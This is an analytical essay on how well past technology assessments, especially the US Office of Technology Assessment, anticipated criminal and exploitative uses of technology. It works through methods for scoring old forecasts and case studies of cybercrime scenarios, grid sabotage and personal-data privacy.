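# How well past technology assessments anticipated malicious and exploitative uses

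## What technology assessment is and who did it

Technology assessment is the structured study of what a technology may do to society, conducted to inform public decisions. The practice developed in the United States Congress in the 1960s. An assessment body is a standing public or academic institution that conducts such studies. The best known was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. Several European parliaments set up offices modeled on it.

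The records of technology assessment bodies offer unusual evidence of how well anyone can foresee people using a technology to steal, deceive or exploit. Expert staff wrote down, at a known date, what effects they expected a technology to have, so readers can compare those expectations with the misuse that followed.

### Where the idea came from

In 1963 the House Committee on Science and Astronautics set up a subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, to find out what scientific advice Congress needed. Research budgets were growing fast, and the scientists worked for the president's agencies. Technology assessment began partly as a way to reduce Congress's reliance on advice from people with projects to promote. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that congressional committees took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money if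 the program is authorized".

Daddario was also worried about the environment. His first bill on technology assessment, in 1967, proposed a board to identify the "undesirable by-products and side-effects" of applied research before they became entrenched, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). A 1971 study for the same subcommittee described the aim as reducing consequences that are "unintended, unanticipated, and unwanted". Pollution was the standard example. The historian Gregory Kunkle argued in a 1995 article, reprinted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, that the concept came from environmental concerns but that Congress voted for the office because members wanted advice independent of the president.

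Some witnesses thought technology assessment could not work. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told the subcommittee in 1970 that it was "conceptually impossible" because human societies were too complex for any committee to work out the effects even of past technologies. He said Congress would do better to charge each polluter a fee. Critics in industry feared that assessment would be regulation in disguise and spoke of "technology arrestment". Daddario and his allies answered that the new office would only supply information and would not make policy, a promise that shaped the office's later work.

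President Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act on October 13, 1972. It gave OTA the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" that uses of a technology might have. This wording is milder and more even-handed than "early warning", the phrase from the hearings and debates of the time that writers often use to sum up the act's purpose. The office was to identify existing or probable impacts, trace cause and effect where possible, compare alternative ways of reaching the same goal, and point out where more research was needed. This list does not mention crime, sabotage or abuse. "Adverse impacts" is broad enough to include them, so OTA was free to study misuse, but no clause required it to.

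### How OTA made a study

OTA opened in early 1974 with Daddario as its first director. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it.

A study normally began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, often joined by the senior member of the other party. OTA's staff checked whether the question was answerable and whether interest in it was broad, and the director then put a proposal to the board. Once the board agreed, the staff chose an advisory panel of technical experts and stakeholders, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. A small project team did the research, hired contractors for particular analyses, and held workshops with other specialists. Drafts went to outside reviewers, sometimes as many as a hundred. Peter Blair, an OTA assistant director, said in 1994 that a typical assessment took 18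 to 24 months and cost about $500,000 in direct spending.

OTA did not ask its panels to agree. Blair reasoned that if a consensus had been available, Congress probably would not have needed the study. The reports usually made no recommendations. They set out policy options and the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to members of Congress. When the board voted to release a report, it vouched for the fairness of the process and took no position on the contents. One board member voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its options. Blair told the story as proof that the system worked, and it probably was. The same restraint can make the forecasts harder to score afterwards, because a report can list options without estimating how likely a danger is.

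The choice of topics matters more for misuse. The Act allowed the board or the director to start a study, but by Blair's account the committees almost entirely determined the agenda. Kunkle described an office that had drifted from Daddario's idea of a lookout into a service that answered requests for advice. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities and lasted barely a year. Technology assessments elsewhere also tended to follow existing concerns. A survey for the National Science Foundation, discussed at a lawyers' conference in 1975, found that only about one assessment in ten started from a new technology, while the rest started from an existing problem. If the same pattern held for misuse, assessors often began work only after theft or blackmail had become a problem, and an "early" assessment was one made soon after the problem appeared.

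That is a limit of the method and doesn't prove that OTA overlooked malicious uses. By 1995 one of OTA's six research programs included arms proliferation and terrorism among its subjects. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who sat on the board, wrote in his farewell tribute that OTA had "usually erred on the optimistic side". He meant this kindly and was referring to its faith that technology could help solve the nation's problems, so the remark is little evidence of whether the staff overlooked criminals.

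### Why Congress closed it, and who does the work now

OTA published about 750 documents, including background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings, so the number of full assessments is much smaller.

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, starting with Congress's own budget. OTA cost $21.3 million in its last full year. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, praised the office's professionals but argued that other agencies did "very much the same thing". Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, later complained that OTA's reports too often came well after the decisions. Accusations of bias were older. After OTA published a sceptical study of President Reagan's planned missile shield in 1984, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA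 staff of setting out to discredit the plan. Three outside reviewers picked by OTA's director commended the study, though Heritage called them unsympathetic to missile defence.

Congress withdrew OTA's funding, and the office closed on September 29, 1995. The Congressional Research Service's account of the debate is almost entirely about cost, overlap, speed and bias, and barely mentions whether OTA's forecasts had come true. The complaint about speed is the most relevant to misuse, because criminals may have already replaced a fraud with a better one by the time a two-year study describes it.

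By then, according to Houghton, Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Community had copied or adapted the OTA model. Britain has its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, Germany the Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, and the Netherlands the Rathenau Institute. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network links such bodies. Some of them added a formal role for ordinary citizens, which critics said OTA lacked. In participatory technology assessment, laypeople study a question and give their own informed judgement alongside experts and organised interests. This could matter a good deal for exploitative uses, because the people affected by a technology seldom sit on expert panels.

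The US National Academies, private non-profit bodies that work under an 1863 congressional charter, do similar studies. Unpaid committees of scientists, engineers and doctors write them, and a study takes about 18 months on average, often after months of contract negotiation. The main difference from OTA is that an Academies committee generally tries to agree on what the government should do. If only two members hold a worry, they have to persuade the others or put it in the report as a dissent, whereas OTA could print it as one position among several. Some members of Congress expected the Academies to fill the gap that OTA left, and for a while they did, as congressionally requested studies rose from about 22 in a two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98. By 2001–02 the number had fallen back.

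Congress now relies mainly on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, although in the 1972 debate Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, had argued against giving GAO the job because it examined things "after the water is over the dam". GAO made its first technology assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), an account of that team's work, reports 32 assessments since 2019, including six in 2024, two of them on generative AI. GAO expected the team to grow from 49 staff to 175. It also publishes two-page briefings that take about three months to produce. GAO often starts assessments on its own initiative, which OTA rarely managed to do. In November 2024 it issued the first of a series on technologies that may matter in the longer term. The Congressional Research Service handles quicker questions and publishes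 broad surveys such as *Science and Technology Issues for the 119th Congress* (2026).

Attempts to revive OTA have continued. Congress did not repeal the 1972 Act, so in principle an appropriation could reopen the office. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final budget dropped the item. Members of both parties introduced another bill in autumn 2026, partly because of AI (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*).

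### Malicious use, exploitative use and enthusiasts

Malicious use means using a technology to harm, steal, deceive or destroy. For example, GAO notes that people have used deepfakes, which are images, audio or video faked or altered with AI, to make pornography of others without their consent.

A use of technology is exploitative when a company, employer or state gains from it at the expense of the people it is used on. Such uses are often legal. For example, a warehouse owner might give packers wrist scanners to speed up their work, then use the second-by-second record to dock their pay for trips to the toilet. The owner may break no law and intend no harm, but still gains the pay that the packers lose.

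Misuse differs from accidents and side effects. In an accident, the technology fails or its operator makes a mistake, as when a chemical tank bursts. A side effect, such as exhaust fumes from a car, comes from a technology that works as intended. A rough way to identify misuse is to ask whether the people responsible would want the harm gone if removing it were free. The car maker would be glad to see the fumes go, but the maker of the pornography would no longer achieve their purpose, and the warehouse owner would lose the docked wages. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a company that knows its product injures people but doesn't fix it because a repair costs money.

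Technology assessment developed around concern with side effects. As late as 1976, a summary of hearings that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) held on technology assessment listed early warning of "unanticipated consequences" among the things an assessment could provide. Misuse fits that phrase badly because the person who plans it anticipates it. People who misuse a technology also adapt to safeguards, as a burglar who finds the door locked tries the window. An analyst can trace a pollutant from the factory to the river without considering anyone's motives, but to foresee a fraud the analyst has to ask who would profit and what that person would try next. Nothing in OTA's procedure prevented its staff from asking this, but whether they did depended on the request, the panel and the people on the project.

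The natural comparison for technology assessors is with enthusiasts, the people whose advice Bartlett distrusted. An enthusiast here is someone who builds, sells or publicly promotes a technology and predicts what it will do. Examples include a computer company founder who gives speeches about the future, an investor who writes about it, and a biologist who develops a technique and tells newspapers what it will cure. The term refers to a person's role, not their attitude, so a builder who also predicts that criminals will abuse the invention is still an enthusiast, and the warning is credited to the enthusiasts. Critics with no stake in the technology and customers who merely like it are not enthusiasts.

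The assessors and the enthusiasts overlapped in practice. OTA put industry stakeholders on its panels, and when it closed, its advisory council included a partner in the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and a retired president of Dow Chemical. Some of what the assessors knew about misuse may therefore have come from enthusiasts who advised them. A fair comparison has to rest on what each side wrote and when. Retrospective technology assessment, which studies what people could have foreseen about an old technology from what was known early on, starts from the same evidence.

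There are four competing views about who, if anyone, foresaw misuse. The first is that official assessors did, because they had time, broad expertise and no product to sell, and that their reports contain the warnings. The second is that builders and other enthusiasts foresaw as much, since they understood the machinery best and some of them spoke openly about its dangers. The third is that the credit belongs to security testers, who attack systems to find weak points, and to victims' advocates, who hear from injured people before any committee does. The fourth, which is close to what Ruff told Congress in 1970, is that nobody can forecast misuse well enough to act on, and that the warnings that now look prescient stand out only because everyone has forgotten the others.

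## How to score a past warning

Choosing between these four views requires a way to judge how good an old warning was. Checking whether the harm happened is not enough, because a warning can come true because it was vague or fail to come true because people acted on it. Assessors met this problem in the 1970s, when they tried their method on technologies whose history was already known.

### Retrospective technology assessment

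In *Choosing Our Technological Futures*, Anderson (2025) writes that retrospective technology assessment began with assessors who wanted to validate and improve a new technique. A team assessed a familiar technology using only information that people could have had before it was fully developed. The team then asked whether this assessment would have described the technology's effects well enough for a government to avoid or soften the bad ones. Anderson uses the example of nuclear power, asking whether an early assessment could have identified the lack of long-term storage for radioactive waste.

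The most important rule is that a team may use only information available at the date of the assessment. A team assessing the telephone as of 1880 may read patents, newspapers and court records from before that year. If those records contain frauds committed by telegraph, it may reason that swindlers will want telephones too. It may not start from a share swindle of the 1920s and search the earlier records for hints of it.

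Researchers have carried out retrospective technology assessments. Coates and Finn's *A Retrospective Technology Assessment* (1979) is a 264-page study of the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. Joel Tarr wrote up a December 1976 conference on the method at Carnegie-Mellon University, and by 1982 there was enough literature for Howard Segal to review.

The 1970s trials gave later scorers a good rule of evidence but no scoring system. It is doubtful that the trials improved anyone's foresight. Anderson writes that the work became another way of doing history and leaves open whether it helped assessors look forward. Lynn White, a historian of the Middle Ages, had been sceptical in his 1973 presidential address to the American Historical Association. He thought assessors lacked "a sense of depth in time", but that historians could not answer specific questions about present technology because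 historical events don't repeat. The habit of consulting history does not seem to have spread among assessors. According to *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* (2017), a paper on how assessors use the past, they seldom consult historical research and mostly come across what they do use by chance.

### Precision, coverage, ranking and false alarms

Scoring a past warning relies mostly on two fractions. Precision is the share of the misuses named in an assessment that later happened. Coverage is the share of all later misuses that the assessment had named.

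precision = named misuses that happened ÷ all misuses named

coverage = named misuses that happened ÷ all misuses that happened

A hypothetical report names 20 misuses of a new technology. Over the next ten years, 15 of them happen, along with 15 others it didn't mention.

| | Happened | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the report | 15 | 5 |
| Not named | 15 | no meaningful count |

Precision is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, because 15 of the report's 20 warnings came true. Coverage is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%, because the report anticipated 15 of the 30 misuses that occurred. Quoting precision alone would hide the 15 misuses it missed. Nobody can calculate an overall "percentage correct", because that would require counting every misuse that no one named and no one committed, and there is no limit to how many of those there are.

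Authors can raise coverage by naming every misuse they can think of, but this usually lowers precision. A report that names only nearly certain misuses will have high precision but be useless.

A false alarm is a misuse that the assessment named as a serious danger but that did not occur in the stated period. Suppose the assessment in the example gave two of its five misses a chapter each and mentioned the other three in passing. Only the two with chapters are false alarms. Each passing mention lowers precision just as much, but readers probably devoted little money or attention to it.

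Ranking is the order of importance that an assessment gave to the misuses it named. Spearman's rank correlation, a standard statistic, compares such an order with the real one. It runs from 1 when the two orders are identical to −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of misuses and d is the gap between a misuse's rank in the report and its rank by actual damage. Suppose a report ranks five misuses from 1 to 5, and their actual losses rank them 4, 5, 1, 2 and 3. The gaps are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, their squares add up to 30, and the correlation is 1 − 180 ÷ 120, or −0.5. All five misuses happened, so precision is perfect, yet a government that followed the report's order would have spent most on the two that did the least harm. The scorer also has to choose the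 measure of damage (money lost, people hurt or deaths) before looking at the outcomes, since each may give a different order. A report that lists dangers without ordering them, as OTA's format allowed, has no ranking to score.

### What makes a warning specific

All these measures depend on deciding whether a warning came true, which depends on how specific it was. A specific warning gives an actor, a means, a victim, a scale and a date. "Criminals will exploit unmanned aircraft" gives only a vague actor and a vague means, so it could hardly turn out false. An invented example of a specific warning is "By 2018, burglars will use hobby drones to find empty houses in British cities, in at least 500 break-ins a year." A police force could act on that, and anyone with the crime figures could check it in 2019.

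A more specific warning has more ways to be wrong. If each of the five details has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the rest, all five are right only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). Scoring the details separately is fairer than marking the whole warning wrong because the burglars committed only 400 break-ins. It also makes little sense to compare the precision of two reports when one gives many dates and numbers and the other gives none.

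### Project 2020

Project 2020, a study of future cybercrime, is a rare case in which forecasters of misuse later published a score for their forecasts. The International Cyber Security Protection Alliance (ICSPA), whose members included the security company Trend Micro, set it up in 2012. Victoria Baines of Europol, the European Union's police agency, led the work. At the launch, Dark Reading's *Europol to lead International Cyber Security Protection Alliance consultation* quoted her as expecting "new criminals, new victims and new kinds of threats".

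ICSPA's *Project 2020 Scenarios for the Future of Cybercrime* (2013) draws on security companies' reports on the threats of 2012 and a review of emerging technologies. It imagines life in 2020 through short stories about a young woman called Kinuko, two companies and an invented country. It sorts the crimes in the stories into seven broad categories, such as "intrusion for monetary or other benefit" and "data destruction", then lists 17 activities that "may be more apparent" by 2020. These range from attacks on power supplies to "cyber gang wars" and a market for devices that scramble mood-recognition software. ICSPA cautioned that the stories were not predictions of a single future and were meant to be plausible in some parts of the world. Scoring them as forecasts is therefore a little unfair, but project members later did so themselves.

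Their review was called *The Benefit of Foresight*. Trend Micro's *Future Imperfect*, a post by a project member, presented it as a chance to see what the team "got right" and what it had missed. According to M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, the participants found that 84% of the cybercrimes they had anticipated had appeared. Dark Reading's *Automation & Pervasive, Connected Technology to Pose Cyber Threats in 2030* (2021) reports that 9 of the 19 technologies they had anticipated were mainstream by 2020, and that 17 had come true "to some extent".

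The 84% is a precision figure because it starts from the crimes the team named. It is unclear what the team counted, since M3AAWG gives no totals. No whole number of hits out of either 7 or 17 rounds to 84% (14 out of 17 is 82%, and 15 is 88%), so the reviewers must have divided up the threats differently or given partial credit.

The test for a hit seems to have been generous. SC Magazine's *From a tech explosion to accidental cyberattacks* (2021) quotes Baines as saying that the overwhelming majority of the threats were "present in some form, at least, by 2020". By that standard, one successful attack on a power company anywhere would count as much as a thousand. The team also forecast that attacks on infrastructure and medical implants would injure people. *Project 2030* (2021), Baines and Ferguson's sequel to the study, mentions a German homicide investigation into a patient's death after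 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. A lenient scorer could count that death as the predicted physical harm, though a strict one would object that nobody had tampered with an implant.

Lenient scoring raises the result for the 19 technology predictions from 47%, when "true" means mainstream, to 89%, when it means true to some extent. Some of the shortfall was deliberate, because ICSPA had admitted it was ambitious about how fast people would adopt new devices. For example, its character Kinuko sees data through augmented-reality contact lenses in 2020. The sequel's heroine, Resila, wears them in 2030, and Dark Reading thought such lenses unlikely even by then.

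The 84% also leaves out every crime that the team failed to name, where its record is weaker. In its threat assessment for 2019, Europol called ransomware "the most widespread and financially damaging form of cyber-attack". The seven categories and 17 activities in the 2013 white paper don't include ransomware or any other kind of extortion. When Baines and Ferguson drew up new categories for the sequel, they added "extortion" and "influence operations", which suggests that these were gaps in the first set.

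A past warning's coverage, the share of known threats it named, would not show on its own how much it missed by leaving out ransomware. Only a ranking by damage would show that ransomware was the biggest threat. Baines and Ferguson compiled a list of 28 threats and methods of attack from what Europol, Interpol and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reporting in 2020. Leaving out ransomware would lower a forecast's coverage of that list by one item, or less than four percentage points, the same as leaving out infected USB sticks sent by post.

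### Beating the naive forecast

A naive forecast assumes that whatever is happening now will continue. Weather forecasters use the same idea when they check whether their methods beat "tomorrow will be like today". One common formula for skill is:

skill = (forecaster's score − naive score) ÷ (100% − naive score)

Project 2020 scored 84%. If a naive forecast of cybercrime would have scored 80%, that represents a skill of 20%, a modest gain. If the naive forecast would have scored 90%, the skill is negative, and repeating the previous year's crime report would have been more accurate.

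ICSPA gave the strongest evidence that the naive score would have been high. It wrote of its seven categories that "the vast majority of these threats were already present to some degree in 2012". Anyone who predicted in 2012 that these threats would still exist in 2020 would have been right about nearly all of them.

The white paper also lists 22 features of the cybercrime landscape of 2012, which can serve as the naive forecast. Eleven of them, including data-stealing programs, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and crime sold as a service, appear in almost the same words in Baines and Ferguson's lists for 2020. The score is therefore 50% on a strict test of wording, though Baines's involvement in both documents helped. On the test of "present in some form", the score would be close to 100%. Hacktivism and forged security certificates are missing from the 2020 lists,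 but neither had disappeared. In 2019, Europol similarly wrote of cyber threats that "many long-standing and established modi operandi persist".

The naive forecaster would also have missed ransomware, since it is not among the 22 features either. Project 2020 deserves credit for describing some threats that a copy of the 2012 list would not have contained, such as hacks of connected cars and wearable devices that cause physical harm. Baines and Ferguson found security companies more aware of such dangers in 2020 than ever before. A more useful score would grade only the threats that were not already common in 2012. It would probably be well below 84%, but it would be a much better measure of foresight.

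### Who does the scoring, and when

Baines and Ferguson describe the review of Project 2020 as one "by the authors". Baines had written the original scenarios. Rik Ferguson was a vice president at Trend Micro, which had supplied the 2012 baseline and paid for a web series based on the stories. The company also sells protection against the crimes in them. This doesn't show that Baines and Ferguson scored the predictions dishonestly, but they had a sequel to promote when they decided whether the German death counted and whether one incident was enough.

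The UK government's *Cyber trust and crime prevention* (2006) reviewed an official foresight project 12 months after the launch of its findings. It aimed to determine "its successes", learn from the process and find next steps. A year is long enough to see whether officials used the findings, but too short to learn much about whether scenarios of the future were any good.

Independent scorers would remove the conflict of interest but not hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. One of Project 2020's 17 activities is "sophisticated reputation manipulation". The nearest incident in the 2013 stories is a fake press release that pranksters put out to ridicule a chief executive, and ICSPA expected reputation manipulation to become more closely tied to profit. A reader who remembers the 2016 American election may misread the phrase as a warning about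 foreign governments spreading disinformation. *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* similarly warns that non-historians who write history risk creating myths by applying today's circumstances to the past.

Scorers can reduce bias by reading the whole report, not just the passage that came true, and by writing down what would count as a hit before they look at what happened. A list of outcomes compiled for another purpose, such as a police agency's annual assessment, is safer than one compiled by someone consulting the forecast. If two people score the warnings separately and then compare results, they will at least find out which warnings are too vague to score.

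### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning can be scored as wrong because it prevented the misuse it predicted. Suppose an assessor warns that thieves will copy the magnetic strips on bank cards, the banks switch to chips, and the thefts never happen. A scorer who looks only at outcomes records a false alarm, which lowers precision. *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* points out that forecasts can affect what they describe because people change their behaviour in response, and some forecasters intend this.

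When a predicted harm doesn't occur, the person who warned of it can claim that the warning prevented it. In Baines and Ferguson's sequel, Resila hopes that when quantum computers break today's encryption, it will be "a damp squib, just like Y2K". Y2K was the fear that software storing years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. Programmers spent years on repairs and little broke, which fits both a successful warning and an exaggerated one.

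Evidence can sometimes distinguish a warning that prevented misuse from a false alarm. A scorer should look for a record that the people who could stop the misuse knew of the warning and changed something because of it before the misuse would have spread. It helps even more to find someone who ignored the warning. For example, if thieves went on copying cards in countries that kept the magnetic strip, the warning was sound and the chips worked, but if the thefts stayed rare there too, the warning was a false alarm. Where neither kind of evidence survives, the scorer should mark the warning "unknown" and report precision twice, once counting such cases as hits and once as false alarms.

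## The case that official assessors saw misuse coming

Defenders of technology assessment argue that OTA's warnings about misuse were right, but that politicians in Congress, who could put off acting, failed to respond to them. When Congress closed the office, Amo Houghton said it was "cutting off one of the most important arms of Congress". Rush Holt, a physicist and New Jersey Democrat who campaigned for years to reopen it, called the closure a lobotomy.

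This argument is strongest for the power grid and personal data. Misuse of the grid is malicious, while misuse of personal data is mostly exploitative and often legal.

### The 1990 report on the power grid

Two congressional committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) how natural disasters or sabotage could cause long blackouts. OTA responded with *Physical Vulnerability of Electric Systems to Natural Disasters and Sabotage* (1990). Its staff used vulnerability analysis, which means identifying a system's weak points and then working out what an attacker could do with them. For each kind of equipment, they considered how easily someone could damage it, how its loss would affect the rest of the grid, and how hard it would be to replace.

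OTA judged large substations more vulnerable than power plants, which had employees on site, or power lines, which crews could repair quickly. Substations contain transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers. A manufacturer normally needed more than 12 months to build a large one. Few substations near cities had any defence beyond a chain-link fence. OTA wrote that saboteurs could destroy some components with explosives "or just high-power rifles", which they could fire from outside the fence.

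The staff then estimated how the damage would grow with the number of sites attacked. Utilities already planned for the loss of any one major piece of equipment, so a single failure should barely affect customers. Destroying two or three well-chosen substations would cause a serious blackout, though in many cases most customers would have power again within 30 minutes. If attackers destroyed more than three, almost any region would face rolling blackouts during peak demand for many months. In the summary, OTA wrote that simultaneous attacks on three to eight sites could cut off nearly all power to a major city or even several states, with partial service perhaps returning within a few hours.

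These estimates had some basis in experience. A consultant to the Department of Energy had counted 386 attacks on American energy facilities in the 1980s, most of them minor. In 1986 saboteurs had simultaneously short-circuited three major lines from the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, at points spread over 30 miles. Guerrillas in El Salvador had at times blacked out as much as 90% of the country.

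OTA declined to say how likely a large attack on the American grid was, calling that question "beyond the scope" of the study. It did suggest, loosely, that a lone saboteur was unlikely to disable as many as eight sites at once and that terrorism in the United States seemed, if anything, to be declining. It described three packages of measures: leaving the matter to the utilities, paying for some inexpensive planning, or investing in walls, guards and spare transformers. It declined to choose among them, writing that there was no "correct" answer.

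### Metcalf and the attacks that followed

In April 2013, gunmen fired rifles at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, from outside its fence. They disabled 17 transformers and did more than $15 million of damage. The utility rerouted power, and there was no wide blackout.

| Part of the warning | What OTA wrote in 1990 | What happened at Metcalf | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Rifle fire, in some cases from outside the site | Rifle fire from outside the fence | Right |
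| Target | Transformers at large substations | Transformers at a large substation | Right |
| Consequence | Regional blackout if three to eight sites fail together | One site damaged, no wide blackout | Untested |

OTA had written that the grid could cope with the loss of a single major component, so the absence of a blackout after the Metcalf attack doesn't count against it. The attack also doesn't confirm the prediction that whole regions could lose power, because that prediction was about attacks on at least three sites.

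OTA deserves only modest credit for its two correct predictions, because anyone who expected earlier kinds of attack to continue would also have named rifles and substations. By 1990 hunters routinely shot at power lines, and saboteurs had bombed or shot at poles and substations near the Wyoming-Montana border during a coal strike in 1987 and 1988. OTA went beyond such a forecast by estimating how many sites attackers would have to disable to black out a region, but the Metcalf attack did not test that estimate.

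Later attacks have come closer. In December 2022 someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for several days. That was far longer than the half-hour OTA had thought typical after the loss of two or three substations, but the blackout covered roughly one county. OTA had concentrated on the main transmission network, where operators can often reroute power. That may not be possible in a rural area. In January 2026 arsonists burned high-voltage cables in Berlin, leaving about 45,000 households without electricity, some for four days. OTA had mentioned that underground cables take much longer to replace than overhead lines.

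The closest match to the 1990 scenario is a failed plot. In February 2023 the FBI arrested the founder of a neo-Nazi group and an associate, who had planned to shoot at five substations around Baltimore on the same day. The weapon, the targets and the number of sites all fit the scenario, but the attackers fit less well. OTA had discussed separatists, anti-nuclear activists, environmental extremists, Colombian drug cartels and Soviet commandos, but its list of likely groups did not include neo-Nazis. A list that long is also a weak prediction, since it commits the forecaster to very little. Police charged nobody for the Metcalf attack, so OTA's warning about likely attackers can't be assessed there.

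Experts still disagree about the consequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* cites press accounts of a 2013 analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states. The analysis reportedly identified 30 critical substations and suggested that losing nine of them at peak demand could black out the country from coast to coast. The Department of Energy's inspector general later reported that officials there considered the assumptions "highly unlikely". In July 2015, 25 years after OTA had set probability aside, the Congressional Research Service still called the real risk of an attack on several large transformers an "open question".

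### Whether Congress ignored the warning about the grid

The defenders' best evidence is how little changed after OTA's 1990 warning. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) quoted OTA's finding that some hostile groups could already black out whole regions. It reported that most substations were still "protected only by a simple chain-link fence", and judged the transmission system more stressed, and so more vulnerable, than it had been a few decades earlier.

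The committee finished that report in 2007, but executive branch officials at the Department of Homeland Security classified it, which kept its warning from the public until the Academies could publish it in 2012. The published text still describes OTA's study as "more than 15 years" old, though it was 22 years old by then.

Mandatory rules came only after the shooting. Utilities had been adopting voluntary security practices for at least 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Metcalf and a series of security exercises changed how the industry and Congress saw the problem. In November 2014 federal regulators approved a standard that requires certain owners of transmission equipment to identify their critical sites, assess the threats to them and carry out plans to protect them. In 2015 the House was considering a bill to create a reserve of spare transformers, one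 of the measures OTA had described in 1990.

The warning was in print for 24 years before anyone had to act on it. Congress did not necessarily ignore good advice, because one of OTA's three packages was to do nothing and let the utilities carry on as they were. The staff wrote that this might be adequate if the threat was low.

The missing probability made that choice hard to fault. OTA estimated that a stockpile of transformers would cost $100 million to $200 million, and that a blackout costs the public $1 to $5 for each kilowatt-hour not delivered. Suppose an attack takes away a fifth of the power of a city that normally draws 5,000 megawatts, and the shortage lasts 30 days:

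shortfall = 1,000,000 kilowatts × 720 hours = 720 million kilowatt-hours

The loss is then between $720 million and $3.6 billion. If a $200 million stockpile would halve that loss, it is worth buying only if the chance of such an attack over the stockpile's lifetime exceeds 56% at the lower price, or 11% at the higher one. Those prices came from blackouts of hours or days, so they may not apply to a month of shortages. A member who thought the chance was 5% had a sound reason to vote no, and OTA offered no estimate of its own.

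Walls were better value. OTA thought that between 30 and 150 substations needed protection, at several hundred thousand dollars each. At $300,000 a site, the total is $9 million to $45 million. The damage at Metcalf alone exceeded the lower figure. OTA suggested paying with a temporary tax of a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which would raise almost $300 million a year. It also wrote that the cheap planning package had "no real disadvantages", which is about as close as OTA came to a recommendation. The complaint of neglect is much fairer for these items.

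The utilities could also have acted, and their own reliability organisation raised the alarm before OTA did. That organisation, the North American Electric Reliability Council, completed a major study of the grid's vulnerability in 1988, and its board adopted security recommendations that October, 20 months before OTA published. Michehl Gent of the council and engineers from several utilities took part in OTA's workshop. The people who ran the grid understood the danger as well as the assessors did and judged it too small to justify large spending. Sabotage accounted for only about 3% of major disturbances between 1984 and 2000, according to the National Research Council, so their judgement looked reasonable for most of that period.

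OTA also predicted slower changes that would make an attack worse. It noted that American factories were losing the capacity to build transformers, and asked whether foreign suppliers would hurry to help in an emergency. OTA was right about the decline in manufacturing. The share of worldwide sales of large transformers going to the United States and Canada fell from about 40% in the 1950s and 1960s to 20% by the late 1990s, domestic manufacturing shrank with it, and imports more than doubled in value between 2005 and 2013. In 2015, the Congressional Research Service found no reports from utilities of difficulty getting the equipment they needed, but no emergency had yet tested whether foreign suppliers would hurry to help.

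### What OTA wrote about personal data in 1981

Unlike the grid warning, which was about a rare crime, the warnings about personal data were about things that companies and agencies would do every day, usually within the law.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981) identified a weakness in the privacy rules of the 1970s. Those rules treated personal information as one side of a bargain, as when a person told a bank their income in exchange for a loan and the bank had to respect the terms. OTA expected people to meet more and more computers that collected information without their knowledge, leaving no bargain to enforce. It noted that very little law covered who owned such information or what the owner could do with it, including secondary use (using it for a purpose other than the one it was collected for).

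One of OTA's examples was a shop till that would record what a customer bought, exactly when and where, and possibly the customer's financial status. The store could keep the record for its own use or perhaps sell it. Another example was political mailing lists, whose operators bought and swapped lists until they had a person's religious beliefs, income, charitable gifts and memberships in one place. OTA wrote that the list then became a political dossier. A seller of personal data had no control over what the buyer did with it.

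The staff also looked at surveillance devices, such as electronic locks that could log the movements of everyone in a building and pen registers that could record the numbers people dialled. OTA wrote that abuse "for illicit purposes" might become a serious problem, but so might apparently legitimate uses, such as employers monitoring their workers. In the chapter on computer security, it added that if the commercial market in personal data grew, "an illicit traffic in stolen information could develop". It summed up the trend as a "glass house society", in which organisations would record people's finances, medical histories, purchases, daily movements and communications, and possibly sell the records.

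Much of this describes the present. Companies known as data brokers buy and sell records of what people purchase, where they go and what illnesses they may have. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in a report released in 2023 that American intelligence agencies have bought such data too. The illicit traffic OTA had in mind also exists. In 2024 criminals offered for sale a huge collection of names, addresses and Social Security numbers stolen from National Public Data, a legal data broker in Florida.

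The forecast had faults. OTA expected wristwatch-sized lie detectors within a few years, but they never became a common tool of surveillance. Its examples were tills, mailing lists and door locks, whereas brokers now get much of their location data from apps on phones that people carry by choice. OTA also gave no figures and hardly any dates. It wrote that some issues would "remain active during the next decade or two", and it hedged many sentences with "may", "could" or "possibly", so few outcomes could have proved them wrong.

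A naive forecaster would also have made some of the correct predictions. Mailing-list operators were already compiling data without consent, and a federal commission had examined the practice in 1977. The predictions that till records would be sold and that stolen data would be traded on a black market deserve more credit, because they went beyond describing current practice.

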